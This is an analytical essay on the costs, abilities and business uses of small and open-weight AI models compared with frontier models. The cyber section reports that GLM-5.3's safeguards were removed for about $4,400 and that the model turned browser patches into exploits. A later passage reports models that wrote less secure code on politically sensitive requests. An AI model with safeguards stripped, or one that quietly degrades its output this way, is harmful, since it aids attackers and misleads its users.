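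Specialised models can be much smaller and need much less compute. Open Athena reports that MarinDNA, a one-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences, is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 despite being trained with about 1,980 times less compute.

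## When is a model below the frontier good enough?

The genetics model MarinDNA only needs to beat Claude at genetics, and a lot of other work is just as narrow. So people can agree about how far small developers trail the leaders and still disagree about whether the gap matters. A clinic that wants its notes transcribed may be happy with last year's best model, while a bank under attack from hackers may need the best one anybody has.

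### The falling price of a fixed ability

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given test score by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on the test by the lowest available price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score in graduate-level science and contest mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute about a factor of 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it used the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models writing many more tokens per answer.

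Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example in which building a complicated piece of software costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. Two years later, the same job costs $500 if prices fall tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold a year. A small firm could afford either price and would not have to train its own model.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. At the low end of both ranges, last year's best performance now costs a fifth of what it did, while this year's best costs three times what last year's did. The best model now costs 15 times as much as one that matches last year's best, so buyers have good reason to ask whether a job needs it. In late 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on the science test at low and medium prices, and closed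 models had the highest scores.

The price of *useful work* is probably falling more slowly than these figures suggest, since distilled models do better on tests than in general use. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, and expects that no model below some size can be a strong general agent.

### Last year's frontier on a home computer

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the science test GPQA in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% the following July. The lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

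Small models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 37 with its reasoning turned off, about what the best reasoning models had scored less than a year earlier. By May its successor, Qwen3.6 27B, was within a point of a DeepSeek model with ten times as many parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6 27B takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on the same kind of gaming card.

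In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) tested whether models running on a laptop could complete a coding task from start to finish. Three models from a few months earlier failed every time. Two new ones, from Google and Alibaba, succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80–100% for three large commercial models. This was a single test, but going from 0% to 90% in four months is a big change for anyone without a budget or a reliable internet connection.

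### Training a small model for one job

A firm can also fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it a little more on examples of one job. Suppose a company has 50,000 customer conversations with good summaries, each about 1,000 tokens long. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs $10 to $45 at the chip prices used earlier. Collecting the examples and checking the results cost far more. But a small firm may have better examples than any AI company, because the firm's examples come from its own customers.

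Airbnb uses a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made over 100,000 variants of Qwen models by March 2026. Many are probably minor, but the number shows how easy it has become to adapt a model.

Amazon's Nova Forge service offers a deeper kind of adaptation. It lets a company add its own data while a model is still being trained, and Reddit has used it to build a moderation model, The Decoder reports. The customer gets a more specialised model but depends on Amazon to make it.

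### What businesses choose

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* argues that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. It reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. An unnamed investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

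OpenRouter's ranking counts tokens, though, and its users can easily switch models. Cheap models may process most tokens while customers spend most of their money on the best ones. If a firm sends 80% of its tokens to a model costing $1 per million and the rest to one costing $10, the expensive model gets 71% of the money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

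After a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported in November that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the largest public collection. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid the Chinese developers, so sales figures leave out much of this use.

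The chairmen see this as a security risk and compare it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. Their recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring companies to list the models inside their products, and building American open-weight alternatives (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Chinese industry experts told Global Times that the inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Both sides could be right, because a cheap model can save a company money and still expose it to risk.

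### Amazon's Ergo, test by test

Eleven days after the House report, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office work. These scores are from Amazon (2026), which ran most of the tests itself. GPT-5.5 belongs to the previous generation of closed models.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
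| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 90.8 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 61.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test of very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 60.1 |

Opus 5.5 scores about three times as high as Ergo on science and very long tasks, though a buyer who looked only at the first two rows might see no reason to pay for it. Amazon drew its two private tests from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo over other open models, but Opus still won both easily.

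On AI SWE, Ergo costs $1.41 per task. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts that at about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which would therefore be about $14. If each failure costs the buyer F dollars to put right, the average cost of a task is:

Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346 · F

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147 · F

Opus and Ergo cost the same overall when F, the cost of a failure, is about $64. If a programmer costs $100 an hour and takes an hour to fix a failure, Opus is cheaper overall. At $10 an hour, Ergo is cheaper unless the average failure takes more than about six hours to fix. Ergo is therefore a better choice where wages are low, as long as failures do no other damage.

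A buyer can also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. That costs about $6.30 per task and solves at least as many tasks as Opus alone. This approach works only if the buyer can spot failures cheaply, which is easier for code with good automatic tests than for legal advice.

Running Ergo privately is expensive. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At one byte each, all the parameters would fill the memory of nearly 14 H100 chips, so a firm would probably rent 16, for $24 to $48 an hour. The same money buys 8 to 16 million tokens of output from Amazon's own service. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon has also tuned Ergo for its own chips, and it is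 unclear how easily others can run it. Most small firms will therefore rent access to Ergo from a large company, even though its weights are open.

### Small errors over long tasks

Very long tasks are hard partly because small error rates compound, as the earlier formula for task length showed. The table shows how many attempts a buyer would have to pay for, assuming any mistake ruins the task and someone can check the result and start again.

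| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Attempts per success at 99% | Attempts per success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 250 | 8% | 78% | 12 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 152 | 1.6 |

If the less reliable model costs a tenth as much per attempt, it finishes tasks of up to about 250 steps more cheaply. On longer tasks, it needs so many attempts that the better model costs less.

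However, people can often check work along the way. If someone splits the 500-step task into ten parts and checks each one before continuing, the 99% model needs only about 1.65 attempts per part. It is then much cheaper than the better model again, provided the checks cost little. Dividing and checking work this way can therefore make up for a weaker model, but it helps less with a research project in which nobody knows until the end whether the first decision was right.

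Giving a small model more time may not solve this either. Erdil expects larger models to gain more from a big inference budget, because smaller ones may lose track of long tasks or miss complex patterns.

Amazon's results also show that a short lag can matter a lot when abilities are new. On its very long tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.7, while their successors in the table of current closed models scored between 44.9 and 72.6. Ergo beat both older models, so it is only a short time behind the leaders, but they improved a lot in that time. The same lag should matter less as these tasks become routine.

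### Attack and defence

In cyber conflict, as in the board games discussed earlier, the side with the better model has an advantage. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and a strong model can find the 80 easiest while a weaker one can find the 60 easiest. If the defender has the strong model and fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker finds nothing. If the attacker has the strong model, it can find 20 flaws that the defender missed. Real models don't find flaws in such a neat order, but a modest lead can still decide who wins.

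Attackers can also succeed without the best model. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. The published fix shows where the flaw is, which makes the attacker's job much easier. Defenders need to deliver updates faster, and a better model wouldn't solve that problem for them.

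Bot Mutiny adds that, according to the House report, removing most of GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost about $4,400. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also cite public reports that someone used a DeepSeek model in attacks on several South Korean banks this autumn. However, polls described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents between June and September. The polls wouldn't capture most attacks on companies, and three months is a short time.

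A small bank or a poorer country has reason to want the best model for cyber defence, since its attackers can already download good ones. It may be able to buy access instead of building its own model, but leading companies sometimes restrict their strongest hacking models to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Research that speeds up research

A better model may also help its owner build the next one sooner. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month, though their progress may have grown much less than their use of the tools.

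According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AI caused the speed-up and a rival continued at the old pace, Anthropic's lead over that rival would grow by a year's worth of progress every year. But rivals use AI agents too, and Anthropic's spending on compute has also grown quickly.

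A laboratory competing to be first has a strong reason to want the best model, but a university studying a scientific question can benefit greatly from a model that is six months old, because the university's results are useful even if a leading company works faster.

### Who keeps publishing?

Anyone who adapts a downloaded model can keep using it, even if the developer stops releasing new ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) makes this point about the companies in the House inquiry. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one model inside a larger system but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. It therefore depends fairly little on any single developer.

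Users depend much more on large developers as a group than on any one of them. If they all stopped publishing, old models would still summarise calls, but nobody without a large budget would get the next improvement. Users who compete against others would be affected first.

Several American companies have become more open since 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made an open-weight model its first major release in July 2026. SpaceXAI released the software behind its coding agent that month, though this is not a model. Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed, so Ergo is a clear change of policy. *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes a larger step by Nvidia, which published the training data and methods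 for Nemotron 3 Super along with its weights. Others now have some of what they would need to build a replacement.

The main signs of a move in the other direction come from China. The House chairmen say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Z.ai has also delayed releasing weights for safety reasons. A US ban could cut off some users even if Chinese companies wanted to keep supplying them.

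Companies' reasons for publishing free models affect how long they are likely to continue. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon sells cloud computing, so both can earn money when people use free models. The chairmen say Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, which could end if the government's priorities changed. A small developer is safest if several companies keep publishing models for different reasons, as they do now.

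### Does adapting a model count as building one?

Anysphere sells Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, as its own, though it built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Adapting a model for coding takes skill, but Anysphere couldn't have made Composer 2 without Moonshot's pretraining.

If adapting counts as building, small firms can already build capable AI. They can start from a good open model, add examples nobody else has, and switch to a better base when one appears. This is also the sensible choice for most of them, because pretraining their own model would cost far more and probably produce a worse one. A poorer country could do the same for schools, clinics and government offices, and spend its money on local-language examples and staff.

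Adapting an existing model isn't enough if building means being able to make the whole system. The adapted model keeps the base model's gaps, such as weak knowledge of a local language, and possibly faults that are hard to see. Bot Mutiny says the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Fine-tuning on customer-service examples wouldn't necessarily reveal or fix such a fault.

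A useful test is whether the builder could make a replacement if every outside supplier stopped publishing models. Airbnb and DoorDash probably don't need to pass this test, because they can choose among many suppliers. A government that relies on AI for defence or essential services has more reason to make sure it can. It could keep copies of several open models and train people to adapt them, which is cheap, or pay for its own pretraining, as Switzerland did with Apertus. Pretraining would make it more independent but wouldn't give it a frontier model, and for a poor country the extra independence may not be worth the cost.
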